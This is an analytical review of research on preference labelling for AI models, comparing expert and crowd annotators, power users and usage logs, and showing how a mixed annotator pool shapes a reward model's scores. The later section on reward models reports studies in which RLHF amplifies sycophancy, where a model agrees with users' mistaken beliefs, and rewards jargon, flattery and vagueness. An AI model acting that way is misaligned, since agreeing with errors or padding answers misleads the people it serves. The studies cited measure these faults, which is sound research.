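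Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) applies a stricter test to about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A session counted as a verified success only if there was hard evidence that the work was done, such as passing tests or a saved code change. Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task itself, regardless of job title, so an accountant who had never programmed but knew exactly which rules a script must enforce could rate as an expert. Among sessions of a similar kind and value, those by novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better.

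The concrete signs make this better evidence than the Copilot labels. The expertise ratings are less reliable because Claude inferred them from the same transcripts, partly from whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user may be rated an expert because the session went smoothly.

None of these studies suggests that models visibly fail demanding users in particular. If these users do have a problem, it is more likely to be faults that a completion label wouldn't record and a hurried annotator wouldn't notice.

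### A public log that errs the other way

Few researchers outside the companies can see logs like Copilot's, so many rely on WildChat. WildChat offered people free access to GPT models through Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers, in exchange for permission to publish their chats. Researchers have since used these chats to train models and build benchmarks, including WildBench.

Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat's mix of tasks and subjects with Copilot's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical and grows as they differ. By task type, WildChat's divergence was 0.34 from Copilot's light users and 0.26 from its heavy users. By subject, it was 0.28 and 0.19, respectively. WildChat is therefore closer to the heavy users on both measures, but still not very close. As the table above shows, even light WildChat users ask about programming more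 often than Copilot's heavy users do, and ask for creative writing more than three times as often.

Hicke and Tomlinson attribute this to an excess of power users, probably drawn in by the Hugging Face site. That may be right, but the log makes individual people hard to track because it identifies them only by scrambled internet addresses. The 2.5 million conversations left after the first round of filtering came from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 per address. WildChat does clearly contain the kind of request that power users make elsewhere.

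Across the full log, 39% of the chats start with a template that appears at least 100 times, which suggests that programs sent many of them. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided the period with the most templated chats by stopping at September 2024, but a template for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney was already common before then. They report that removing the templates doesn't change their trends.

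Paid annotators who make up prompts, and the graduates in Scale's pool, mostly ask about ordinary things, while WildChat leans towards code and fiction. A company that added WildChat prompts to its labelling queue to fix prompt mismatch could easily end up with a larger share of code and fiction than the general public sends. WildChat over-represents some demanding users, but it would add few of the prompts that professionals such as surgeons send, since health questions are rarer in WildChat than on Copilot and legal questions are about as common.

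### Doctors and lawyers

The best evidence on experts' prompts comes from Scale. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 583,043 prompts that Scale's contributors sent in its free chat application between October 2024 and September 2025. The study took each person's latest job title from a résumé and used a language model to assign it to one of 12 professions. Job title is a rough measure of expertise, since a qualified lawyer who now works in sales would count as a layperson, and someone who manages a hospital's records might count as a medical professional.

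Another classifier used Scale's difficulty levels to grade the prompts by the schooling needed to answer them. It rated 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts in their own field as highly difficult, and 50.7% of legal professionals' prompts in theirs. In both fields, professionals' prompts were much more likely to be highly difficult than other people's. Software engineers also asked harder technical questions than outsiders, but the gap was smaller. That makes sense, because many more people write programs without an engineering job than plan operations without a medical one.

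Professionals also asked more about surgery, severe psychiatric disorders and patient records, while the public asked more about tiredness, exercise and skin conditions. This difference is reassuring because it doesn't depend on the difficulty scale. The scale alone would be a slightly circular test, since grading questions by required schooling naturally ranks one about surgical recovery above one about sleep.

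However, a group can send harder prompts on average without sending most of the hard ones. Healthcare professionals wrote only 11.02% of the health prompts. If the classifier rated at least 8% of everyone else's health prompts as highly difficult, laypeople sent more of the highly difficult ones than professionals did. In law, where professionals wrote 3.73% of the prompts, the threshold is 2%. Both calculations assume that the difficulty ratings and the shares cover the same prompts. Even among requests for pleadings, motions and briefs, legal professionals wrote only 16.58%.

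A company that wants lawyers to label legal briefs should therefore choose prompts by task rather than by sender. Otherwise it would miss most of the briefs, including those from people least able to notice an invented precedent.

Scale's contributors are not typical users either. The company sells expert labelling and recruits people to do it, so its pool probably contains a higher share of professionals than the public does. Specialist questions are a small part of general traffic; Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) classes 5.5% of its prompts as expert.

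### A few people account for much of the use

Power users matter to a company partly because they send so much traffic. At Duke University's health system, clinicians use a tool called Scout to search and summarise patients' records. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months and defined power users as the top fifth by tasks per active day. The table compares these power users with the most active users in the WildChat and Codex studies, which use quite different cut-offs.

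| Service | Who counts as most active | Share of users | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout (Yeh and colleagues) | Top fifth by tasks per active day | 20% | 59.0% of tasks |
| WildChat (Zhu and colleagues) | At least 10 sessions over at least 15 days | 26% | 42% of sessions |
| OpenAI, personal accounts (Johnston and colleagues) | Anyone who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 16.5% of output tokens, counting only Codex |
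| OpenAI, organizations' accounts (Johnston and colleagues) | Anyone who used Codex in the past 28 days | 17.3% | 63.3% of output tokens, counting only Codex |

The Codex rows overstate the differences between people, because an agent working for an hour on one request writes far more than a chatbot answering a question. Scout's figures are easier to interpret. Its power users ran about 90 tasks each and everyone else about 16. If Duke picked tasks at random for labelling, power users would supply most of the sample despite being a fifth of all users. If it picked users at random and took one task from each, they would supply only a fifth. Neither method is wrong, but the typical request in a reward model's training data would differ between them.

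Scout is also useful because nearly all of its users work in healthcare, so its heavy and light users differ less in professional training than those of a consumer service. The median task used 0.63 million tokens for power users and 0.39 million for other users. Power users may have searched further back rather than done harder work, since the cost of a task depends heavily on how far back the user chose to search. The median cost was $1.51 for a search of a patient's whole history and $0.13 for a search of the past 30 days. Not all power users were regular users, since 12.1% of them used Scout on only one day, and four questions in a single afternoon were enough to qualify as a power user.

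Johnston and colleagues write that Codex's heavy users run longer and more complex tasks. Among sampled users with personal accounts, the share who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Part of this rise could come from people using Codex more often, since someone who sends 200 requests is much more likely to include a big one than someone who sends five.

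The most senior specialists are not the heaviest users at work either. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 17 million messages from 1,764 organizations that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, six months after each started using it. Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer than average. Analysts and marketing staff were also unusually heavy users.

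Message counts don't measure difficulty, and a director who writes twice a week may send the hardest prompts in the company. But the result is evidence against treating power users as experts, because a company that recruited annotators from among its most active business users would get many trainees.

### Long sessions

Most of the evidence so far leaves out long sessions by design. The Scale and Zhu analyses use only the first prompt of each conversation, and Scout treats every task as separate.

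Later messages appear to be easier where researchers have studied them. In Codex threads from May 2026, the first request was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Johnston and colleagues suggest that people start with the big job and then ask for narrower refinements. But the fourth request comes much earlier in a conversation than the two-hundredth, and human working time is a poor measure of what makes a late request hard. A colleague might need only five minutes to "do it the way we agreed", but only if they remember the agreement.

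*TraceLab* (2026) analyzed coding-agent sessions and found that a few very long ones dominated. At the median step, Claude was already working with about 126,000 tokens of earlier material, roughly the length of a novel. At one step in a hundred, it had more than 918,000. An annotator could hardly judge such a step fairly in the roughly ten minutes that WebGPT's annotators spent on each comparison.

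This shows that late steps would be hard to label, not that users in long sessions send harder prompts. Anthropic's June report contains a hint that they do, since conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations had about one and a half times as many turns as those of the worst-paid third. But a pattern in somewhat longer work conversations may not hold for sessions of hundreds of messages, and the long conversations in which people work through a personal crisis would score low on nearly every measure described here.

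Experts are therefore the only group for which there is good evidence of harder prompts, and that evidence comes from one company's classifier and applies only in their own fields. The Copilot study shows power users moving modestly towards code and writing, while the other logs mostly show how much they use the models. The assumption that long sessions contain harder prompts is reasonable but untested, and testing it would require a measure of difficulty that accounts for the whole conversation.

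## Do experts and experienced users judge answers differently?

Experts send harder prompts in their own fields, and a company can respond by labelling more of those prompts. Paying experts to do the labelling makes sense only if they choose different answers from the usual annotators when both see the same pair. The same condition applies to hiring people who use the models heavily. Usage logs rarely show two people judging the same answers, so they can't show whether these groups judge differently.

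### Two pools, the same answers

MultiPref, a public set of preference labels, comes close to the ideal test. Four people judged each of its 10,461 pairs of answers, which six models wrote in response to 5,323 prompts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper that uses the dataset to train reward models, two of the four were ordinary crowdworkers and two were experts, meaning people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Annotators could prefer either answer clearly or slightly, or call a tie.

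*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared a pool of two experts with a pool of two crowdworkers. A pool of two often has no majority, so Jha kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too. The pools gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. In most of these cases, one pool called a tie and the other picked a winner. The pools picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs.

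Jha then ranked the six models twice, once with each pool's labels, and got the same order both times.

A ranking of models can stay the same even when experts and the crowd disagree on individual pairs of answers, because it averages over many pairs and opposite disagreements cancel out. Suppose the two groups compare two models on 100 pairs and pick opposite winners on ten. If the experts favour the first model on five of those ten and the crowd favours it on the other five, its win rate is the same in both groups. Jha suspects that such reversals matter more for a reward model, which trains on the labels for individual pairs, but didn't train one to test this.

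The disagreements in MultiPref didn't fully cancel out. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Both win rates in a pair can change, so the gap between them changes by more, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Most neighbours in the ranking were 2.5 to 11.1 points apart, but one pair was only 0.8 points apart. Jha calculates that this pair had a 38% chance of swapping places, and that the whole ranking had a 28% chance of at least one change.

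Longer rankings are less stable because they put more models into the same range. Twenty evenly spaced models would be about 1.1 points apart, and each neighbouring pair would have roughly a one in three chance of swapping. With 19 such pairs, the chance that none swaps is about 0.66^19, or less than one in a thousand. Jha estimates the probability of at least one change at 0.86 for ten models and 0.9997 for twenty.

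Public rankings can be even longer, with Arena (2026) listing 422 models in November. The top ten were within 28 rating points of each other, and adjacent models among them were one to seven points apart. A seven-point lead means winning about 51% of direct comparisons. A different pool of annotators would almost certainly change the order somewhere in such a list. That matters to a company advertising first place, but much less to a user choosing between two nearly equal models.

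### How much would one pool disagree with itself?

The 9.2% is evidence about expertise only if two groups of the same kind of people would disagree less often. Jha doesn't report such a baseline. The two experts who judged the same pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, including cases where one of them called a tie.

A simple calculation shows how much chance could explain. Ignore ties, and suppose that expertise makes no difference at all. Every annotator independently picks the more popular answer with probability p = 0.82 and the other with probability q = 0.18. Two annotators agree with probability p² + q² ≈ 0.705, so both pools are unanimous on about half of the pairs. They are unanimous for opposite answers with probability 2p²q² ≈ 0.044. Among the doubly unanimous pairs, the share of reversals is therefore

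2p²q² / (p² + q²)² ≈ 0.044 / 0.497 ≈ 0.09

Two identical pools would thus reverse each other about as often as Jha's experts and crowdworkers did. The example assumes that two annotators from the same pool disagree only 30% of the time, well below the 50.1% among the experts, although ties make the two figures hard to compare. It also unrealistically treats every pair as equally difficult. The real contribution of chance could be smaller or larger than in the example, but it is unlikely to be small.

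Jha's other comparison supports the same suspicion. It uses MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six models. Its recruited judges were mostly graduate students with expertise in the topics of the questions, according to *MT Bench*, the dataset's online description. Jha compared them with the benchmark's own authors, and the two groups named opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 cases. Neither group was a lay crowd, yet they reversed each other almost as often as experts and crowdworkers did in MultiPref. (That is only about 21 reversals, so the true rate could easily be a few points higher or lower.)

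*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports the missing kind of baseline for another task, spotting hate speech in German TikTok content. An expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with individual crowdworkers more (average Cohen's κ of 0.65) than the crowdworkers agreed with each other (0.47). However, this was a single expert, and the crowd's figure covers 1,200 items instead of the same 120.

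In MultiPref, the shift in win rates is better evidence than the reversals that the pools judge differently. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons. By a rough calculation, if the pools had the same tastes and differed only by chance from pair to pair, a model's win rate would typically move by about one percentage point or less. The observed standard deviation was 1.9 points. This doesn't prove that degrees caused the shift, because all the labels came from only 227 people, and a few prolific annotators with strong tastes could have moved the averages.

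The reasons annotators disagree also give grounds to doubt that degrees matter much here. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs. In the sample of these disagreements they read, length played a part in 38% of cases, formatting in 20%, vague prompts in 20% and errors in the answers in only 14%, with some cases in several categories. Subject expertise doesn't help anyone decide whether an answer needs headings. However, the 14% may be too low, because the researchers who sorted the cases could have missed errors that only a specialist would notice.

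### Do LLM judges choose like the crowd?

Companies often replace annotators with LLM judges and check them against human labels, so it matters whose labels they use. Jha ran three open models as judges on a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs, showing each pair in both orders. All three matched the crowd's verdict more often than the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The largest gap was for a Qwen model, which matched 53.8% of the crowd's verdicts and 46.9% of the experts'.

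Those figures cover only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Across all pairs, the gaps shrank to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and the margins of error for two of them reached zero. Swapping the order of the answers had a much larger effect, reversing the judges' choices on 24% to 45% of pairs.

Jha first thought the expert labels might be noisier. In that case, the most consistent judges should have leaned most strongly towards the crowd, but they leaned least, and Jha withdrew the explanation. The judges may instead have learned crowdworkers' tastes from preference labels in their own training, but Jha couldn't test this without knowing what those labels were. The lean may also depend on the task, since *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) describes emotional-support conversations in which the experts and LLMs agreed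 with each other but not with the crowd.

A company that reports how often its judge agrees with "humans" should therefore say which group of people it means, although for these three judges, choosing a different group would change the agreement rate by only a few points.

### Planted mistakes

MultiPref has no answer key, so a reversal in its rankings can't show which pool was right. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this problem by planting the mistakes. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, language errors and factual errors, and edited the answers where necessary. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

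The crowd was 377 experienced Mechanical Turk workers. The 20 experts had at least a master's degree, in any subject, from an English-speaking country, and judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Wu and Aji turned the votes into Elo ratings, the chess version of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

Crowdworkers rated the correct long answers 1091 and the long answers with several major errors 1025. That 66-point gap means the correct answer would win about 59% of the time. Experts rated them 1162 and 892, which implies about 83%. Crowdworkers even rated the long answers with major errors above correct answers of half the length (1025 against 970), while experts strongly preferred the short correct ones (1029 against 892).

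The experts' ratings are imprecise because some versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons. The crowd and the experts agreed little more than chance would predict (κ = 0.08), but both groups often called ties, and neither agreed much better with GPT-4. Still, the gap on major errors is so large that chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

The experts presumably read more carefully than the crowdworkers. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, while the crowdworkers could submit a choice after 20 seconds. A gap in knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference, because Wu and Aji chose questions that the general public could answer, and doubting the coffee advice doesn't require a master's degree. A company with this problem might solve it by paying annotators for more time or testing them with planted errors, which would cost less than hiring specialists. That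 wouldn't help with questions that need training, such as the surgeon's.

### Trained writers and general readers

Creative writing gives the clearest evidence that training changes people's preferences. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Readers then chose the better of two passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The readers were the writers themselves, who never judged their own work, and 516 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific.

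In one version of the experiment, the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions and sample passages as the writers. In another, the researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

| Question and type of AI | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
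| Better written, AI with instructions only | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, AI trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, AI with instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, AI trained on the author's books | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which make the preferences look more extreme. For writing quality, the trained writers' odds ratio of 0.13 corresponds to choosing the AI passage 27% of the time, though it could be misread as an almost eightfold preference for human work. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Because every pair contains one of each, this squares the odds of choosing the AI passage. Taking the square root of 0.13 gives the actual odds, 0.36 to 1, or 27%. The figures for AI given only instructions come from this conversion. The other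 figures are the researchers' own, and the conversion reproduces them.

Even with the exaggeration removed, a gap of 30 percentage points on the quality of ordinary AI prose is large. Careless labelling by both groups probably doesn't explain it, because the trained writers agreed moderately well about quality (κ = 0.41) and so seem to have shared a standard. The general readers hardly agreed (κ = 0.08), and their 57% is a slight average preference among people with very different tastes.

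The general readers all had degrees, much like Scale's contributors, so a pool of graduates could easily reward prose that professional writers dislike. Whether that would be a mistake depends on the user. It would serve a novelist who wants help with a chapter poorly, but most people who ask a chat model for a story are not novelists, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their general readers as broadly representative of people who buy books. The 28 writers also came from a small group of programmes and had written the competing passages, so they may have recognized and preferred a style they had all learned.

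Trained writers disliked the AI passages partly because of a recognizable AI style. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the AI passages written from instructions but only 3% of those by models given extra training on an author's books. Trained writers were much less likely to choose a passage that Pangram rated as probably AI, while general readers didn't mark such passages down. Clichés explained about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the writers' choices. After the extra training removed most signs of this style, the writers slightly preferred the AI's prose.

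### Does using AI change how people judge it?

People who read AI text every day might come to notice the same habits without any training in writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested how well nine freelancers could tell AI articles from human ones. Five often used language models for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting. The other four never used them, or used them only for other things. On a first batch of 60 articles, half by GPT-4o, the frequent users recognized 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 3% of the human ones as AI. The others recognized 56.7% and mislabeled about half, which is close to chance. They were still confident, rating their certainty at 4.03 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.39 for the frequent users.

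The frequent users then judged articles by Claude and o1-Pro, a more advanced OpenAI model, as well as articles the researchers had reworded or made to sound more human. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles. They relied on words that AI models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", on formulaic structure and on vaguely optimistic endings. The other freelancers tended to suspect any fancy word or neutral tone.

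The experiment can't show that using AI caused the skill, because it had only nine people. Russell and colleagues started with five, noticed that the one who edited AI text every day did almost perfectly, and recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Those people may have been good at spotting clichés before they used ChatGPT, since they used it for several tasks that editors do every day. The skill also didn't always carry over to new models. One frequent user recognized 86.7% of the GPT-4o articles but only 16.7% of those by o1-Pro and none of the humanized ones.

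People who recognize AI text don't necessarily dislike it. The office manager may be tired of cheerful openings, or may no longer notice them and be glad that the spreadsheet works. The trained writers' choices in Chakrabarty's experiment suggest that people who are sensitive to AI habits prefer text without them, but those readers were selected for their writing, not for their use of AI. Learning whether power users choose differently would require showing daily users and newcomers the same pairs of answers and asking which they prefer, which neither study did.

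### Expert prompts on Arena

Public rankings give much larger numbers, but people there vote on answers to their own prompts. In November 2025, the site then called LMArena introduced Arena Expert, a separate ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts that it classes as expert. A month later, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the scores of 139 models on general and expert prompts, after adjusting for the style of the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 scored 1460 and 1465 on general prompts, but 1545 and 1440 on expert ones. At those scores, Opus would be expected to win about 49% of direct comparisons on general prompts and 65% on expert ones.

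Opus 4.5 gained more on expert prompts than any other model in the comparison. Models that did extra reasoning before answering typically gained 15 points, and the others typically lost nine. Even a 15-point gain is larger than the gap between any two adjacent models in Arena's current top ten.

LMArena attributes the differences to experts' higher standards. The data can't confirm that, because LMArena doesn't know which users are experts. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the ranking identifies expert prompts by their specificity and the depth of reasoning they need. A student who pastes in a pharmacology exam question can therefore count as an expert. The site's help page instead describes expert prompts as coming from "expert contributors".

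Opus's lead on these prompts may come from specialists noticing faults in Grok's answers that other people miss. It may equally be that the questions are harder and Opus answers them better in ways any reader could see. Arena could test these explanations by showing the same expert prompts and answers to voters with and without the relevant training.

Automatic sorting also adds error. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 79% of the prompts its newer classifier labeled "hard", a broader category than expert, were hard, and that the classifier found only about 60% of all hard prompts. If the expert category has similar errors, the true differences between expert and ordinary prompts could be larger than the scores suggest.

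### Votes by profession

Scale knows its voters' jobs. In the study that compared professionals' prompts with other people's, Gu and colleagues also analysed 108,176 votes between pairs of answers. They predicted the votes with one formula that ignored profession and another that let the predictions vary by profession, which added 209 parameters. The larger formula fit the votes significantly better, with a likelihood ratio statistic of 392.62, or 304.65 when the researchers also accounted for the topic of the prompt (p < 0.001 for both).

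A significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but the effect behind it can be small. Adding 209 useless numbers would improve the fit a little by matching random quirks in the votes, and the likelihood ratio would average about 209, with a standard deviation of about 20. A result of 304.65 is far outside that range, so profession, or something that goes with it, almost certainly matters. But the excess of about 96 is spread over more than 100,000 votes. An excess of that size would appear if profession typically moved the probability of choosing one of two evenly matched answers by about 1.5 percentage points, from 50% to 51.5%.

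The Akaike information criterion, a standard rule for deciding whether extra detail makes a formula better at predicting new data, supports the same conclusion. Its penalty is two points for each number added to the formula, or 418 here, which is more than either likelihood ratio. By that rule, Scale would predict future votes better by ignoring profession.

An average like this could hide bigger differences in small groups, such as doctors voting on medical answers. It could also overstate the role of profession, because some people voted many times and the test treats each vote as independent. Accounting for topic also doesn't remove differences in difficulty. A software engineer's question about a failing server cluster and a student's question about a spreadsheet may both be classed as "technology".

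The same problem affects Scale's comparison of votes on coding tasks. Among 32,535 such votes, software engineers rated all four versions of Claude 4.5 higher than people in other professions did. This may be because engineers judge code better or because the models are stronger on the work engineers bring. The comparison group also included data and IT specialists, many of whom presumably write code, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate experts from laypeople.

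Engineers also don't share a single taste that Claude or any other model could match. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 programmers judged 2,944 pairs of Python programs. All had a software engineering background and a computer science degree, and had passed a qualification test. The programs in each pair solved the same problem but differed in one respect, such as readability or the number of comments. Three programmers rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B).

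Two programmers' ratings of the same pair of programs differed by 1.74 points on average. For pairs that differed in their comments, the average difference was 1.93, almost the same as the 1.94 expected from two people choosing whole numbers from 0 to 5 at random. The programmers weren't necessarily choosing at random, since firm but opposite views could also produce a large difference. Even for computational efficiency, where one program could be measurably faster, the average difference was 1.67. Some programmers judged efficiency by the worst case and others by the typical case.

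Mokhova and colleagues chose these pairs to bring out matters of taste and didn't include laypeople, so programmers may still be better than laypeople at spotting broken code. But choosing labelers by job title alone isn't enough for a company that wants its model to comment code the way its users like. It needs to find out which users want comments, because another hundred qualified programmers would probably be just as divided.

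## What does the gap do to a reward model?

A reward model gives each answer a single score, even if the people who labelled it wanted different things. When several groups of annotators label similar prompts, the score is a compromise between them, and how much each group counts depends largely on whom the company hires.

### One score for a mixed pool

Suppose annotators fall into groups, such as lawyers and everyone else, and each group has its own scores for answers. The probability that a label on prompt x favours answer A over answer B is then

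P(A preferred | x) = Σ w_g(x) σ(r_g(x,A) − r_g(x,B))

The sum runs over the groups g. The weight w_g(x) is the share of labels on prompt x that group g supplies, r_g is the group's own score, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model gives each answer only one score. For a single pair, the difference in scores that best fits the labels is ln(P / (1 − P)).

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) points out that standard training treats labels from such a mixture as if everyone shared the same scores. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the result a reward model for a "mythical user".

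In the earlier example of two legal briefs, A is fluent but cites an invented precedent, and B is clumsy but sound. Suppose, using made-up figures, that general annotators pick A 60% of the time and lawyers pick it 20% of the time. If lawyers supply 5% of the labels, A is picked 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 20% = 58% of the time overall, and the reward model scores it 0.32 higher than B. If lawyers supply 60% of the labels, A is picked 36% of the time and scores 0.58 lower. The two briefs score equally when lawyers supply 25% of the labels, and B scores higher when they supply more.

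This calculation doesn't include users. If lawyers supplied 5% of the labels, the weight would be 5% even if half of a company's customers were lawyers.

Matching the annotators to the users wouldn't necessarily help either. If lawyers supplied 16.58% of the labels, their share of requests for briefs and similar documents in Scale's logs, the pool would still pick A 53% of the time. Yet the other people asking for briefs presumably don't want invented precedents any more than lawyers do. They just can't spot them. Where experts are right about a matter of fact, their labels deserve more weight than their share of the traffic. (The weight depends on the prompt, so a company wouldn't need to hire lawyers for a quarter of its whole pool. It could send the briefs to the few lawyers it has.)

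Strong preferences can't make up for a group's small numbers. Even if the lawyers never picked A, at a 5% share they would lower the pooled figure only from 58% to 57%. Aouad and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which 70% of people prefer one option by 1 unit and the other 30% prefer the alternative by M units. The majority picks its option 73% of the time, so the pooled figure is at least 51% and the reward model favours that option however large M is. With M = 10, choosing it makes people worse off by 2.3 units on average.

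This assumes that one person's strength of preference can be compared with another's, which is debatable. In a less extreme test, with simulated people modelled on real users, standard training produced rankings that differed from the population's average preference on 12% of pairs.

### How training widens a small lead

A gap of 0.32 looks harmless, but its effect depends on how hard the company trains the chat model to raise its score. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant, λ, multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard solution, which in this notation is

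π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x,y)/λ)

Here π₀ is the probability that the starting model writes answer y, and π is the probability after training. With two answers, training multiplies the odds of A by e^(gap/λ). The table applies this to the legal briefs, assuming that λ is 0.1 and that the starting model writes A and B equally often.

| Lawyers' share of labels | Labels favouring A | Reward gap | Trained model's answers |
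|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | +0.32 | A about 25 times as often as B |
| 16.58% | 53% | +0.13 | A about 4 times as often as B |
| 25% | 50% | 0 | A and B equally often |
| 60% | 36% | −0.58 | B about 315 times as often as A |

In the top row, 42% of the labels favoured B, but the trained model almost never writes it. With λ = 1, it would write B 42% of the time, matching the labels. The strength of training determines how much the model favours the answer that most labels preferred.

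Real training doesn't reach this exact solution, and companies combine several reward signals. The result also depends on how often the starting model writes A. If it wrote A in only one of every hundred answers, the same gap of 0.32 would raise that share to about one in five.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the direction of the gap predicts sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

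They then had a chat model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the winner more likely to agree with the mistake on prompts where agreement scored higher, and more likely to correct it on the others. So training on a reward model can also amplify good judgement, and corrections scored higher on most of these prompts. The experiment is weaker evidence about annotators, because it started with finished reward models and didn't cover who had labelled their data.

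### Prompts that nobody labelled

If annotators never saw anything like prompt x, the reward model has no labels to fit for such prompts. Its score for an answer to x then depends on what it learned from other prompts and from its original training on text.

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a small reward model on 25 pairs of answers from each of six datasets, four of which had supplied its training data. Three people estimated how many out of ten readers would prefer each answer. The reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.73 on the four training datasets and 0.38 on the other two.

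Despite the drop in correlation, the average error grew only from about 22 percentage points to 26.5. Familiarity also wasn't the only factor, since one of the familiar datasets, a set of summaries, had a correlation of 0.47, the same as the unfamiliar PRISM conversations. Most of the drop came from prompts with several good answers, where the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.25. For prompts with one correct answer, it fell from 0.84 to 0.69, but only ten of the unfamiliar pairs had such prompts. The experiment therefore suggests that reward models extrapolate poorly on matters of taste, but it included too few factual examples to show much about matters of fact.

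The gap may be less of a problem for facts, since general preference training at least didn't make a reward model worse at the legal tasks in *LegalRewardBench*.

The language model that a reward model is built on can also shape its scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models trained on identical preference data but built on different language models, including Llama and Gemma, and found that they differed systematically in the values they rewarded. An odd score for a legal brief may therefore not come from the annotators, and replacing all of them might not change it.

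### Answers that annotators can't check

An annotator who can't check a precedent has to judge the answer by something else, such as length, layout or a confident tone. If enough annotators do this, the reward model can learn to score those features directly.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such habits in four reward models. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the reward models'.

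The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, compared with about 50% expected from random choice. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness. They disagreed least on lists, at about 15% of pairs.

To find out where the habits came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, the preference data behind all four models. When only one of two answers used a list, that answer was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. If jargon were the only difference between two answers, that 54.4% would correspond to a reward gap of 0.18, and training with λ = 0.1 would make the chat model use jargon almost six times as often as plain language.

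The people who judged the rewritten answers did not generally like the exaggerated features. The average correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for the reward models' choices. For four of the five features, including jargon, the judges were Prolific participants who had passed a general test for AI tasks, not specialists. This is evidence against the idea that reward models learn to favor jargon from untrained annotators who are impressed by it. Another explanation is that answers with more jargon in ordinary training data are often better for other reasons, and the reward model learns to score the jargon itself highly.

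The labels do matter, though. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was labeled worse, the reward model's disagreement with people fell, but only from 39.4% to 32.5%, and it rose slightly for lists and flattery.

None of this evidence compares annotators who could check the answers with annotators who couldn't. Wu and Aji's experiment with planted mistakes is better evidence that annotators overlook errors, but Wu and Aji didn't train a reward model on the judgements. The two studies each cover half of the argument, and nobody has yet followed the same mistakes from annotators into a reward model.

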